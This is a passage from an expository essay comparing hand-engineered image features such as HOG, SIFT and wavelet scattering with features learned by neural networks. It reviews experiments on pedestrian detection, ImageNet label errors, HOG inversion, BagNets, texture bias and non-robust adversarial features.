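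Checkerboards was still the best published method on Caltech in the middle of 2015. At that time, Zhang, Benenson and colleagues asked experts to mark the pedestrians in the same images by eye for *How Far are We from Solving Pedestrian Detection?* (2016). The experts made about a tenth as many errors as the leading detectors. The best networks of the time also depended on channel detectors to propose candidate boxes.

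Networks then took over in pedestrian detection too, though hand-designed channels still had some use during the transition. In the experiments in *What Can Help Pedestrian Detection?* (2017), adding these channels to a network reduced false alarms on background objects and made the boxes more accurate. *Pedestrian Detection with Autoregressive Network Phases* (2018) reports a miss rate of 6.45%, or 4.36% on a corrected set of labels. Current work mostly uses a newer benchmark, CityPersons. In *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025) matched the state of the art on that benchmark with what they call a rather simple network.

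Hand-engineered pedestrian detectors were still improving when networks overtook them. Their miss rate fell from 56% to 18.5% while the channels stayed the same, and Zhang, Benenson and Schiele concluded in 2015 that these features "have not yet saturated". This doesn't fit the idea that experts had run out of useful things to write down by 2012.

### Hand-engineered features against people

In *Human vs. computer in scene and object recognition* (2014), Borji and Itti compared 14 models with people on seven sets of images. Nearly all the models were hand-engineered, including HOG, SIFT and several texture descriptors, and each used an SVM as its classifier. HOG was the best single feature on the two largest sets of photographs, but it classified only 27.2% of images correctly on SUN, which has 397 kinds of scene, and 33.3% on Caltech-256, which has 256 kinds of object. Guessing would give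 less than half a percent on either. On amateur sketches of 250 kinds of object, people got 73% right, while the best model, which used features designed specifically for sketches, got 57%.

On a few tests the models beat people. When people saw photographs of six kinds of scene for less than a tenth of a second each, they named 77% correctly, while the better models scored above 80%. Some models also did better at saying whether a briefly shown picture contained an animal. Borji and Itti attribute this to people having too little time to extract the useful information in the image. Most models also outscored people when photographs of objects were cut into blocks and shuffled, since counts of edges and textures depend little on position.

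Borji and Itti also checked whether each model confused the same pairs of categories as people did. HOG was among the closest matches overall, but the agreement was low, and no model resembled people on every test. Some texture features classified scenes well but made quite different mistakes from people.

Borji and Itti's results show how accurate a standard classifier using a fixed feature could be with 50 training images per category, and that people did much better on sketches when they had time to look. The results don't measure the accuracy gap, because Borji and Itti tested no deep networks.

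### Label errors at the top of the scale

Contest winners long ago got below the 5% error of a trained person on ImageNet, and researchers now mostly report top-1 accuracy on its 50,000 validation images. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled all of these images and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong. That figure includes the 3.8% of images that show nothing from any of the 1,000 categories. A third of the images show objects from more than one category, and the official label often depended on the search term that had found the picture.

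EVA-02, the best of the ten models they tested, agrees with the original label on 91.3% of the images that have a valid category. Their counts imply that a model that was always right, and always chose the officially labelled object when there were several, would agree on only 91.4%. EVA-02 gives a correct answer for about 97% of the correctly labelled images, so to reach 91.3% it must also agree with roughly a third or more of the wrong labels. Presumably it learned these mistakes from similar ones in the training images. General-purpose models that depend less on ImageNet's labels gain more from the correction. GPT-5.4 goes from 72.5% to 77.6%, while EVA-02's score hardly changes.

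Harder test sets don't necessarily solve the problem. ImageNet-Hard collects images that models tend to get wrong, and a model often "fails" because the label is wrong. In an earlier relabelling, raters rejected every proposed category for 6% of all validation images. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) reports that they did so for 39% of the validation images that its checks could trace in ImageNet-Hard.

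Wrong labels have little effect on the 2012 gap, since the Toronto and Tokyo entries were scored against the same labels and both were far below the highest accuracy those labels allow. They do matter for measuring how much wider the gap is now, because two networks that both score around 91% could differ a good deal in how often they classify images correctly.

### How much of the gap comes from the features

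The 2012 entries in the table all used the same training images, so extra data does not explain the gap between them. When the Toronto team added further ImageNet photographs, its error fell only from 16.4% to 15.3%. In the detection contest, the winning mAP rose from 22.6% in 2013 to 43.9% in 2014, but the organisers estimated that each enlargement of the training data added only 1 to 4 points. The 2013 winner, a mostly hand-engineered system from Amsterdam, gained 3.7 points from the larger detection set, and R-CNN gained 3.1. Networks also kept improving on a fixed set of images. *MAPS* (2026) lists networks trained only on the contest's own images, with top-1 accuracy ranging from 56.5% for AlexNet to 84.1% for ConvNeXt-Base, a much later design.

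On a small benchmark, the choice of training images can matter more than anything else. Omran and colleagues trained one pedestrian detector on photographs from another collection and then on Caltech's own video. Its miss rate on Caltech fell from 50% to 35% with the same features. Tuning could matter nearly as much. Zhang, Benenson and Schiele cut the miss rate of an existing channel detector from 44.2% to 32.6%, mainly by using a larger template. A 10-point difference between published pedestrian detectors is therefore weak evidence that one has better features.

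The ImageNet contest avoids the data problem, but it compared whole systems, so the 10-point gap combines the effects of several differences. AlexNet's features and classifier were trained together so that each suited the other, which is called end-to-end training, while Tokyo's Fisher vectors did not change in response to the classifier's mistakes. AlexNet's training also needed a great deal of computation on graphics processors, and we can't tell from the results how much a hand-engineered entry would have gained from similar computation.

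R-CNN comes closest to isolating the effect of the features, because Girshick and colleagues also tested it without part of its training. On PASCAL VOC 2007, the HOG-based deformable parts model scored 33.7%, and R-CNN without box adjustment scored 54.2%. This R-CNN had learned its features from ImageNet and then adapted them to PASCAL's categories, a step called fine-tuning. Without fine-tuning or box adjustment, R-CNN scored 46.2%, and its features were as fixed as HOG when the SVMs were trained on them. So adapting the features to the task accounted for about 8 of the 20 points, and about 12 remained when a linear classifier was trained on fixed features.

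Those 12 points are the best available estimate of what better features alone were worth, but the two systems also differed in other ways. R-CNN scored proposed boxes, while the deformable parts model slid its templates over the whole image. This probably mattered little, since the Amsterdam system used proposed boxes with SIFT and beat the deformable parts model by less than 2 points on the 2010 test. A bigger difference is that R-CNN's network was first trained on 1.2 million labelled ImageNet photographs. HOG has no way to use such labels, so this can be seen as an unfair advantage or as the whole point of learning features. Where the features came from doesn't affect the question of what people can describe. After training, they were a fixed set of measurements that nobody had written down, and a linear classifier could use them much better than HOG.

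Learning features from data did not by itself produce a large gain, however. Girshick and colleagues list two earlier attempts to improve the deformable parts model with learned features, one based on typical fragments of outline and the other on a dictionary of 100 small patches. In their developers' own tests, these scored about 2.5 and 4 points higher than HOG. Replacing AlexNet with a deeper network, while leaving the rest of R-CNN unchanged, raised the score with box adjustment on the 2007 test from 58.5% to 66.0%. The size of the gap therefore depends heavily on which network learns the features, and the 12-point estimate applies only to AlexNet.

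## What held hand-engineered features back

A HOG detector that stops improving may have the wrong features, too little training data or a poor learning algorithm. In the early 2010s, researchers disagreed about which was the problem, and a few ran experiments to find out.

Features can impose a limit that nothing later in the system can remove. Suppose 100 windows have the same HOG descriptor, and 70 of them contain a car. A classifier has to give all 100 the same answer, so the best possible one answers "car" every time and is wrong about 30. Statisticians call this unavoidable error the Bayes risk. Nobody can calculate it for HOG on real photographs, but if one system scores 60% with HOG features, then the best possible score with HOG is at least 60%.

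### More data and better models

Zhu, Vondrick and colleagues (2012), in *Do We Need More Training Data or Better Models for Object Detection?*, began with the data. They paid online workers to label about ten times as many objects as PASCAL provided in 11 of its categories, roughly 81,000 in place of 6,000. On these they trained rigid HOG templates, with several per category so that a bus seen from the side and a bus seen from the front could each have one. The detector uses whichever template fits best:

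$$S(I)=\max_m\,\bigl[w_m\cdot\phi(I)+b_m\bigr]$$

Here *φ*(*I*) is the HOG descriptor of the window, and *w* and *b* are the weights and the constant of template *m*.

At first, extra examples sometimes made the detector worse because of how it was trained. In the SVM formula, the sum of penalties grows with the number of examples while the term that keeps the weights small does not, so a value of *C* that suits 100 faces is too high for 900. The penalty for a single window also has no upper limit, so a few unusual faces can distort the whole template. A face that scores −9 adds 10 to the sum, as much as ten faces that score 0. A template trained only on frontal faces made 470 errors on the full training set, while one trained on faces from every angle made 900.

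Zhu and colleagues then chose *C* separately for each amount of data and sorted the examples by viewpoint. Accuracy rose with more data, but it levelled off at about ten templates with about 100 examples each. In an extended version of the study, *Do We Need More Training Data?* (2015), they plotted accuracy against the logarithm of the number of examples and found roughly straight lines, which means that each equal gain in accuracy requires multiplying the data by the same factor. Even for motorbikes, the category with the steepest line, reaching an average precision of 95% would take about 10¹² examples.

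This looks like a performance ceiling, but HOG was not the cause. The same team trained other models on the same features and got much better results:

| Model, all using HOG | Faces | Buses |
|---|---|---|
| Separate rigid templates | 76% | 56% |
| Templates with shared parts, only in arrangements seen in training | 78.5% | 64% |
| Deformable parts model | 79% | 63% |
| Shared parts that people had marked, only in arrangements seen in training | 85% | not tested |
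| Parts that people had marked, free to move | 91% | not tested |

A deformable parts model is mathematically equivalent to about 10²⁰ rigid templates, one for each arrangement of the parts. Because the templates share parts, every photograph of an eye helps train all the templates that contain an eye. The model can also handle arrangements that never occurred in training. The best face model needed fewer than 200 training faces, and Zhu and colleagues estimated that separate rigid templates would need 10¹⁰ faces to match it. They used the result to dispute a common view at the time that the field should work on better features rather than better learning algorithms.

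The improvement from 79% to 91% also came partly from human knowledge. People had marked landmarks on the training faces, and the researchers had linked neighbouring parts in a tree to keep the outline of a face connected.

Faces are unusually regular, though. On PASCAL's categories, the deformable parts model also stopped improving with more data. *Context Forest for efficient object detection with large mixture models* (2015) reports the same pattern, with accuracy growing roughly with the logarithm of the number of images and then levelling off. Another detector, built from individual training examples, kept improving but stayed less accurate. These experiments rule out HOG as the cause of the rigid templates' ceiling, but they don't show why the parts model stopped improving.

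### Turning HOG back into pictures

Carl Vondrick, who had worked on the data study, looked for the answer in the detector's mistakes. A list of thousands of gradient totals is hard for a person to interpret, so in *HOGgles* (2013), Vondrick, Khosla and colleagues converted HOG descriptors back into pictures. *Visualizing Object Detection Features* (2015) extended this work.

Many different pictures have the same descriptor, so there is no exact way to reverse the calculation. The researchers instead built a dictionary of about 1,000 pairs, each consisting of a small fragment of a picture and the matching fragment of a HOG descriptor. A training procedure chose the pairs so that the same mixture of fragments would reproduce both the picture and the descriptor, for about a million patches of real photographs. To invert a new descriptor *φ*, the program solves

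$$\alpha^*=\arg\min_{\alpha}\;\lVert V\alpha-\phi\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert\alpha\rVert_1,\qquad x=U\alpha^*$$

The columns of *V* are the HOG fragments and the columns of *U* are the picture fragments. The program finds amounts *α* of the HOG fragments that sum to nearly *φ*, with a penalty that favours using few fragments. It then adds up the matching picture fragments in the same amounts to produce the picture *x*.

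In the study, a deformable parts model confidently detected a car in a patch of sea. The picture made from that patch's HOG descriptor does seem to show a car. Other confident false detections also looked correct in such pictures. Parts of buses detected as chairs looked like chairs, and a bunch of cherries detected as a person looked like a person. An early draft of the study, *Inverting and Visualizing Features for Object Detection* (2012), concluded that "the features are to blame" and that neither more data nor a better learning algorithm would remove these errors.

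These striking examples were selected from one type of error. *Diagnosing Error in Object Detectors*, a study of the same generation of systems, found that the most damaging problems were sensitivity to object size, badly placed boxes and confusion between similar objects. It concluded that progress would take many kinds of improvement. Also, two descriptors that look alike to a person can still differ in ways a classifier could use.

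HOG can even bring out things that people miss. In a photograph of a man in a dark room, the background is almost invisible, but an image reconstructed from the photograph's HOG descriptor shows a wall, a lamp post and a chair. They appear because HOG adjusts for local contrast, which amplifies faint edges.

### People as the classifier

Vondrick and colleagues measured how well people could do the classifier's job. They took about 5,000 windows per category from the top detections of a deformable parts model on PASCAL VOC 2007. About a fifth of the windows contained the object. Online workers saw only a picture made from each window's HOG descriptor and answered whether it showed, for example, a chair. Twenty-five people judged each window, and the researchers averaged their answers to get its score. They used these scores to draw a precision-recall curve for people, as they would for a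 detector.

People tied with the deformable parts model on cars and did slightly better on chairs. They did slightly worse at detecting people, which the researchers suggest may be because humans tend to find human figures in abstract drawings. The most room for improvement was on cats. When the team repeated the chair test with the original colour patches, the workers' answers were almost perfect.

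In this reasoning, a person stands in for an ideal learning algorithm. If an ideal learner does well with the photograph and badly with the descriptor, the descriptor must have discarded information needed for the task. If the parts model already does as well as an ideal learner with the same descriptor, a better algorithm will not help. Vondrick and colleagues concluded that there was "still some performance left to be squeezed out of HOG", but that the parts model was probably close to the limit.

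This depends on the picture preserving everything in the descriptor, but the method loses fine detail. A much slower program recovered more detail by running for days, adding random triangles to a picture and keeping only those that improved the match. Small descriptors also gave blurred pictures. On a harder test, workers chose among all 20 PASCAL categories and named the right one for 38% of the pictures, compared with 5% expected from guessing.

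People also had little or no practice with such pictures, though experience with HOG might not have helped much. On the standard diagrams of HOG, which draw each cell's gradients as small strokes, doctoral students in computer vision named 23% of objects correctly, and online workers named 19%.

Both problems would make people do worse than HOG allows, so their score is a minimum for what is possible with the descriptor, as is the score of any other system that uses it. The results for chairs and cats are therefore good evidence that the parts model had not reached HOG's limit, but the tie on cars is only weak evidence that it had. For the same reason, the drop from colour patches to HOG pictures is the most that the descriptor could have reduced performance on those chairs.

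The choice of windows also complicates the test, because the parts model had already picked out all of them. People therefore got no credit for objects it had missed, and the wrong windows were ones that a detector had already misclassified from their HOG descriptors. According to a footnote in the 2012 draft, the test can only rank detectors relative to one another.

### How good people are at learning from features

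An earlier experiment gives a reason to doubt that people are ideal learners. In *The Role of Features, Algorithms and Data in Visual Recognition* (2010), Parikh and Zitnick gave online workers and ten standard classifiers the same feature measurements. The workers saw the measurements as heat maps, grids of coloured blocks in which each colour stood for one number. They studied labelled examples, then sorted new ones into six or eight categories without seeing the photographs.

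People never beat the best classifier, even though Parikh and Zitnick counted only the most accurate quarter of the workers. People did about as well as one of the simplest methods, which copies the label of the most similar training example. Their accuracy stopped improving after 4 to 16 examples, while the classifiers kept improving with more. When the test included exact copies of training examples, people did no better on those than on new ones.

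People's accuracy depended heavily on the display. On one task, they got 34% right when the numbers appeared as coloured bars and 50% right with heat maps. In *Human-Debugging of Machines*, which sets out the general method of replacing part of a system with people, Parikh and Zitnick describe a trade-off in which an abstract display prevents people from using what they know about the world but doesn't engage their ordinary vision. The HOG pictures presumably engage it much better, but they also let people use a lifetime of seeing chairs, which no classifier of that period had. How close this brings people to an ideal learner is unknown.

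Parikh and Zitnick also compared how much the classifiers' accuracy depended on the features, the algorithm and the amount of data. Features mattered most in four of the five sets of images. In the fifth, indoor scenes, the classifiers did badly whatever the researchers changed. The ranking depends on which alternatives they tested. The features ranged from simple colour counts to properties that people had labelled by hand in two of the sets, so the large effect of features isn't surprising.

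### Replacing one stage at a time

In *Finding the Weakest Link in Person Detectors* (2011), Parikh and Zitnick applied the method to a detector based on the deformable parts model. They used 100 photographs from PASCAL and 50 from an older, easier collection, and people took over different stages:

- To find parts, ten workers looked at each small patch and chose a label such as head, torso, hand or foot.
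- To judge the arrangement, workers saw a map with a different colour for each part and decided whether it showed a person.
- To remove duplicate detections, workers saw the whole image or map and drew one box around each person. With the whole image, they could also use the surroundings as a clue.

The fully automatic version of the parts model scored an average precision of 0.46 on the PASCAL photographs. Having people find the parts raised average precision by as much as 0.24, and having them handle duplicates and surroundings added as much as 0.15. Having people judge the arrangement of the parts made no consistent difference, so the model's handwritten penalty for misplaced parts, with its parameters fitted by training, worked about as well as human judgement.

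This does not show that HOG was the weak point, because a worker who labels a patch replaces both the HOG features and the classifier that uses them. Workers also looked for named parts, while the parts model can use any fragment that helps.

Another comparison in the study comes closer to isolating the features without inverting HOG. Accuracy on isolated windows fell substantially, especially on PASCAL, when workers saw only the strength of the gradient at each pixel relative to its surroundings. Removing only the colour or lowering the resolution had little effect. The colour result makes it less likely that the near-perfect score on colour patches of chairs was mainly due to colour, although Parikh and Zitnick tested only the detection of people.

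The gradient images kept the exact position of every edge, which HOG doesn't record. So some useful information was probably lost before HOG computed its totals. But workers still found people reliably when they saw a whole gradient image. The loss mattered mainly when judging a window by itself, as HOG detectors did.

### What kind of limit this was

HOG very likely discarded information that its detectors needed, though the size of the loss is uncertain. This is a limitation of one descriptor, because Dalal and Triggs chose to ignore an edge's exact position and which side of it is darker, and someone could just as easily write a formula that keeps those details. The pedestrian detectors that combined gradients with colour channels were still improving in 2015. A limit on what people can describe would apply to every formula anyone could write, and none of these experiments tested that.

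A defender of the argument can reply that the hard part is choosing which differences between images to ignore and expressing the rest in a form that a simple classifier can use. Nobody wrote a formula that did this as well as a trained network. Raw pixels keep all the information in an image, but a linear classifier does badly with them. Learned features also discard a great deal. When Vondrick and colleagues inverted the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, they got blurry pictures with roughly the right shapes and colours, although some of the blur may come from their method.

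Even so, people could often say which properties would help. In the 2010 experiment, some of the features were people's answers to questions such as whether an object is round, is furry or has a head. On the PASCAL images, these answers were much more informative than any measurement a program had computed. Parikh and Zitnick warn that this comparison may be unfair, since someone may call an object furry only after recognising it as a cat. Similarly, the workers who labelled patches for the person detector knew that a head was worth finding and could recognise one, but nobody had written a formula that found heads in pixels nearly as well.

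## What learned networks added

Trained networks detect heads in images far better than any formula people had written by 2012. This has three possible explanations. A network may have more features than a team of experts could write. It may have features that would have been easy to write if anyone had thought of them. Or it may depend on features that people cannot perceive or name.

The strong reading of the argument is that much of what networks compute lies outside human description. Only features that people cannot perceive or name would support it. If nobody thought of a feature, someone can still find it in a trained network and describe it. If there are too many features, people can describe any one of them but may lack the time and memory to describe them all. Most of the evidence comes from hybrids that combine ingredients from a network with older, hand-designed methods.

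### Learned features in the old recipe

Visual words ignore where in the picture each patch lies. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, kept that rule but let training produce the measurements of each patch. Their networks, called BagNets, classify a picture in three steps:

1. A modified ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 50 layers, turns each small square patch into 2,048 numbers. Brendel and Bethge shrank most of its filters to a single pixel, so that nothing outside the patch could affect these numbers.
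2. A linear classifier turns the 2,048 numbers into a score for each of the 1,000 ImageNet categories.
3. The program averages each category's scores over all the patches.

With patches of 17 by 17 pixels, each about 0.6% of a 224-by-224-pixel picture, a BagNet reached a top-5 accuracy of 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet. A system can therefore match AlexNet without any information about how the parts of an object fit together. With patches of 33 by 33 pixels, a BagNet reached 87.6%. Brendel and Bethge put the older bag-of-features systems at up to 75%.

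Because the patch scores add up, anyone can look up which patches led to a decision. A BagNet often recognises a tench, a large fish, by fingers in front of a greenish background. People hold up their catch for the camera, so this feature reflects ImageNet's photographs more than the fish itself. The network recognises grooms mainly by the place where the suit meets the neck. People had not thought of these features, but anyone can describe them after seeing the patches.

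Brendel and Bethge's conclusion is closer to the "too many features" explanation. They suggest that ordinary networks rely on "a large number of relatively weak and local statistical regularities", and that these networks improved on the older systems mostly by tuning a similar strategy better. In one test, they covered the 100 small squares that a BagNet scored as most important, about an eighth of the picture, and the average confidence of an ordinary ResNet-50 in its original answer fell below 0.3. When they chose the squares with standard methods that inspect ResNet-50 itself, its average confidence stayed between 0.38 and 0.55. But deeper and more accurate networks also combine distant parts of the picture in ways that a BagNet cannot.

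Only the way BagNets combine patches is easy to interpret. The 2,048 numbers for each patch come from dozens of layers of learned weights, which Brendel and Bethge did not try to describe. The exact patch scores matter little. When they replaced every score in the 33-pixel BagNet with a yes or a no, using a well-chosen threshold, top-5 accuracy fell by only 3 to 4 points. Most of its accuracy therefore depends on 1,000 rules, one per category, that determine which patches count as evidence. The rule for terriers, for example, would have to cover every way that a small piece of a terrier can look.

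### A second layer on top of SIFT

Networks are also deeper than the older systems. *Deep Fisher Networks for Large-Scale Image Classification* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) tested the effect of adding a layer to a system built on SIFT and colour features. A standard Fisher vector summarises the patches of the whole picture in a single step. Simonyan and colleagues first computed Fisher vectors for many small, overlapping regions, compressed each to 1,000 numbers and joined the results from neighbouring regions. They then computed a second Fisher vector over the whole picture and gave the classifier the output of both layers.

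On the 2010 ImageNet test, the extra layer raised top-1 accuracy from 55.4% to 59.5%, compared with 61% for AlexNet. Top-5 accuracy rose from 76.4% to 79.2%, which cut the gap to AlexNet's 81.7% from 5.3 points to 2.5. If AlexNet averages its answers over altered copies of each test image, the gap fell from 6.6 points to 3.8. The two systems also made different mistakes. When Simonyan and colleagues multiplied the class probabilities from the Fisher network by those from their own copy of AlexNet, top-1 accuracy rose to 66.8%, from 62.9% for the copy alone. Some of that gain would probably have come from combining any two good systems.

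Simonyan and colleagues added trained weights as well as depth. Their compression step used about 82 million weights trained on the image labels, more than AlexNet has in total. They did not try an untrained compression, so their result cannot separate the value of depth from the value of more learning.

The single-layer version allows a rough comparison with BagNets. Its SIFT patches measured 24 by 24 pixels in pictures resized to 100,000 pixels, again about 0.6% of the picture, although it also used other scales. Both systems used linear classifiers. The Fisher vectors scored 76.4% and the 17-pixel BagNet 80.5%, so learned features added perhaps 4 points at this patch size, though the two test sets differ. Going from 17 to 33 pixels added another 7 points for the BagNet. Larger patches can vary in many more ways, and handwritten measurements may have fallen furthest behind on them.

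A stronger classifier also helped the old features. *Deep Network Classification by Scattering and Homotopy Dictionary Learning* (Zarka, Thiry and colleagues, 2019) cites a top-5 accuracy of 78.4% for Fisher vectors followed by a small neural network like the last layers of AlexNet. A standard copy of AlexNet scores 79.1%. The Toronto entry reached 83.6% in the 2012 contest, partly because the team averaged several networks. A good part of the 10-point gap in that contest may therefore have come from the classifier and the averaging rather than the features.

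### Filters written as formulas

Scattering networks keep the layers of a convolutional network but take the filters from a formula. Stéphane Mallat, a mathematician, introduced them in 2012. The filters are wavelets, which are short ripples with a particular width and direction. The main measurement uses two of them in turn:

$$S(u)=\bigl|\,|x\star\psi_1|\star\psi_2\,\bigr|\star\phi\,(u)$$

Here *x* is the picture, the star means sliding a filter over it, *ψ*₁ is a fine wavelet and *ψ*₂ is a coarser one. The bars keep the strength of each response and drop the exact position of the ripple. The last filter, *φ*, averages the result over an area around the point *u*, typically about 16 pixels wide. With only the first wavelet, the measurement is much like SIFT, which also adds up edge strength by direction. Averaging removes information about how that strength varies within the area, so the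 second wavelet captures some of it first. Four widths and eight directions give 417 measurements for each colour channel, or 1,251 for all three.

Small shifts and distortions hardly change these numbers, which is enough for simple pictures. A linear classifier on scattering measurements misclassifies only 0.8% of handwritten digits. *Generic Deep Networks with Wavelet Scattering* (2013) reports that, on the Caltech collections of object photographs, two scattering layers with no learning were about as accurate as two layers trained on ImageNet. A more elaborate version, in *Deep Roto-Translation Scattering for Object Classification* (2014), matched features that other researchers had learned without labels.

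ImageNet is much harder for fixed measurements, and researchers have added learning to them one piece at a time. The table combines results from *Scaling the Scattering Transform* (2017), Zarka and colleagues' 2019 paper, and *Separation and Concentration in Deep Networks* by Zarka, Guth and Mallat (2020).

| What training added to the fixed wavelets | Year | Top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A linear classifier | 2019 | 44.7% |
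| A classifier with two hidden layers | 2019 | 65.3% |
| A dictionary and a linear classifier | 2019 | 73.7% |
| A dictionary and a classifier with two hidden layers | 2019 | 81.0% |
| Mixing of channels after each wavelet stage, and a linear classifier | 2020 | 79.5% |
| The same, with a thresholding step at each stage | 2020 | 89.3% |
| A ten-layer network on top | 2017 | 88.6% |
| *For comparison: AlexNet* | | 79.1% |
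| *For comparison: ResNet-18, fully trained* | | 89.1% |

The dictionary is a set of 2,048 learned patterns, *D*. At each position, the program approximates the scattering measurements *β* as a sum of a few patterns, in amounts *α*:

$$\alpha=\arg\min_{\alpha\ge 0}\;\tfrac12\lVert D\alpha-\beta\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert\alpha\rVert_1$$

This is almost the same calculation that Vondrick and colleagues used to turn HOG back into pictures, but here the patterns were trained to improve classification. Only about 4% of the amounts are above zero, so each position uses around 80 patterns. The approximation is poor, with an error about half the size of the original measurements, but the same classifier scores 79.3% on it, 14 points more than on the original measurements. Most of the benefit therefore comes from what the dictionary leaves out. Zarka and colleagues explain that the formula already handles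 shifts and small distortions, but that removing clutter while keeping the differences between classes needs some learning from labels.

The 2020 network applies learning after every wavelet stage. A channel is a map of one measurement across the picture, such as the strength of fine vertical ripples. At each point, learned weights mix the channels by replacing their values with weighted sums of those values. A further step re-expresses the result and shrinks each value toward zero by a fixed threshold, setting smaller values to zero. With a threshold of 1, for example, 0.4 becomes 0 and 3 becomes 2. Before the final classifier, every filter that compares one place in the picture with another still comes from a formula, and the network matches ResNet-18. In their conclusion, Zarka and colleagues call the properties of the learned mixing weights a major open problem.

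A recent network shows the same division. ConvNeXt V2 Tiny has 6,624 spatial filters of 7 by 7 pixels, each acting on one channel, and mixes the channels in separate steps. Earlier work had found that eight shapes could replace all these filters. Lindeberg, Babaiee and Kiasari (2025), in *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters*, wrote the eight as formulas. Six measure differences between neighbouring positions, one blurs and one sharpens. They then fixed these filters and trained the other weights. Top-1 accuracy on ImageNet was 82.5%, compared with 82.8% when the filters were trained too.

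This design relied on trained networks. The eight shapes came from studying trained filters, a fully trained network determined which shape went where, and the other weights started from an earlier round of training. When Lindeberg and colleagues put their formulas into the trained network and changed nothing else, it scored only 65.7%. By my count from the filter sizes, the formulas replace only about 325,000 of the network's 28.6 million weights, or roughly 1%, and most of the other weights mix channels.

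So people can write the spatial filters, even for a modern network, but they have not written the enormous list of which measurements to combine and which differences to ignore. That favours the explanation that there are too many features, but doesn't settle the matter, because a learned combination of channels might have a simple meaning or none that anybody could state. *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* (2026) uses a setting where this should be easier to study. It starts from a network that computes a scattering transform of texture images exactly, then trains it further, so everything training adds is a change to a known algorithm.

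### Features that nobody had proposed

The early layers of a trained network contain many features that a designer would expect. In InceptionV1, the first layer is mostly edge filters and colour-contrast detectors. Some neurons in the second layer respond to an edge at a given angle regardless of its exact position or which side is darker, much as HOG does. The third layer has detectors for lines, corners and small curves, which later layers use to build larger curve detectors.

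High-low frequency detectors, which appear in the fourth layer, are the standard example of a feature that nobody expected. Each detector has positive weights for fine patterns on one side of its patch and for smooth ones on the other. Neurons in the next layer combine this signal with changes in colour and ordinary edges to detect object boundaries.

This feature was well within reach of people writing formulas, and existing mathematics had come close to it. If a picture has fine detail on the left and is smooth on the right, the first scattering step, |*x* ⋆ *ψ*₁|, gives high values on the left and values near zero on the right. The resulting map has an edge in the middle, and the coarser wavelet *ψ*₂ responds to it. The scattering measurement does not record which side has the detail, so it is not the same detector. But the formula, which responds to this kind of boundary, dates from 2012,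 eight years before researchers described the neurons.

Other early features are just as easy to explain. One neuron detects black-and-white areas. It has negative weights for a range of colours, so it responds only when they are all absent. Others detect places where fur parts. These examples do not show how much of the accuracy gap comes from features that people had overlooked, because finding a feature does not measure how much it adds to accuracy.

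By the fifth layer, many neurons no longer have a simple description. Some seem to be a step toward detecting an animal's body part but also respond to many other things. These could be features that people cannot name, but descriptions may also be missing because the neurons were studied so briefly. The first five layers contain 1,056 neurons, and the researchers who sorted them into families gave many of them only a few minutes' attention. They also regarded some of the families as groupings of convenience.

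### Texture and local shape

In 2019, Robert Geirhos and colleagues reported that networks trained on ImageNet recognise objects by texture, whereas people go by shape. They tested both on images whose shape and texture conflicted, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant, which they made with a program that repaints one picture in the style of another. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape about 96% of the time and ResNet-50 about 22%. This seemed to show that networks see very differently from people, and it influenced years of research.

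*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) found several problems with the test. The repainted pictures kept some contours and colours from the source of the texture, so the "texture" included pieces of shape. The texture also covered the background, which gave it more area than the object's shape. And people answered by clicking icons that showed outlines, which may have nudged them towards shape.

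Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time from 800 photographs of 16 kinds of object. They disrupted shape by cutting each picture into a grid of tiles and shuffling them, and reduced texture by smoothing the surfaces while keeping strong edges. Twenty people saw each picture for a fifth of a second. The table gives accuracy as a share of each viewer's accuracy on the original photographs.

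| | Shuffled, 3 by 3 tiles | Shuffled, 6 by 6 tiles | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| CLIP, trained on pictures with captions | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The basic ResNet-50 lost about a fifth of its accuracy after smoothing removed texture, and almost three quarters after small tiles were shuffled. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks depend mainly on local shape, meaning short stretches of contour and small parts. This agrees well with BagNets, because the small tiles are about 37 pixels wide, so nearly every 33-pixel patch in a shuffled picture would cross a seam. The test is imperfect because smoothing leaves some texture behind, shuffling creates false edges that may confuse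 a network, and a ResNet-50 had already classified most of the photographs with high confidence.

The balance also depends on the task. Burgert and colleagues found that networks trained on satellite images relied much more on texture, and that many of those trained on medical images relied on colour.

Whichever account is right, texture is a poor candidate for something that people cannot describe. Vision researchers were describing it with texton counts long before 2012. Someone who wants to predict a network's answers needs to know whether it uses texture where a person would use shape, but that can be stated in one sentence.

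### Patterns that people cannot see

An adversarial example is a picture with changes too small for a person to notice, chosen so that a network gives the wrong answer. In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues asked whether these changes are meaningless quirks of one network or contain patterns that help to predict what ordinary pictures show. One of their experiments used CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes:

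1. Take a training picture, for example of a dog, and compute a tiny change that makes a trained network classify it as a cat.
2. Label the altered picture "cat", although it still looks like a dog, and do the same with the rest of the training set.
3. Train a new network on these pictures alone, then test it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

To a person, nearly all the training labels look wrong. When the researchers picked the false labels at random, the new network still classified 63.3% of the ordinary photographs correctly. In a stricter version, all images of a given class received the same false label, so a network that learned from the visible objects would answer wrongly. Accuracy was still 43.7%, compared with 10% for guessing. The tiny changes must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in ordinary photographs and are associated with the right class. Ilyas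 and colleagues called them non-robust features, because a slight change to the picture can reverse them.

This is the best evidence that networks use information people cannot perceive, but later work has limited what it shows. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial changes from which a new network learned nothing useful, so at least some of them are just quirks. In 2023, Ang Li and colleagues found that non-robust features were of little use to networks trained by other methods, such as filling in hidden parts of a picture. These features therefore look more like shortcuts that suit one kind of training than general facts about images. Networks trained to resist adversarial changes usually lose some accuracy on ordinary pictures, but such training also makes the task harder in other ways, so it is unclear how much of the accuracy gap non-robust features explain.

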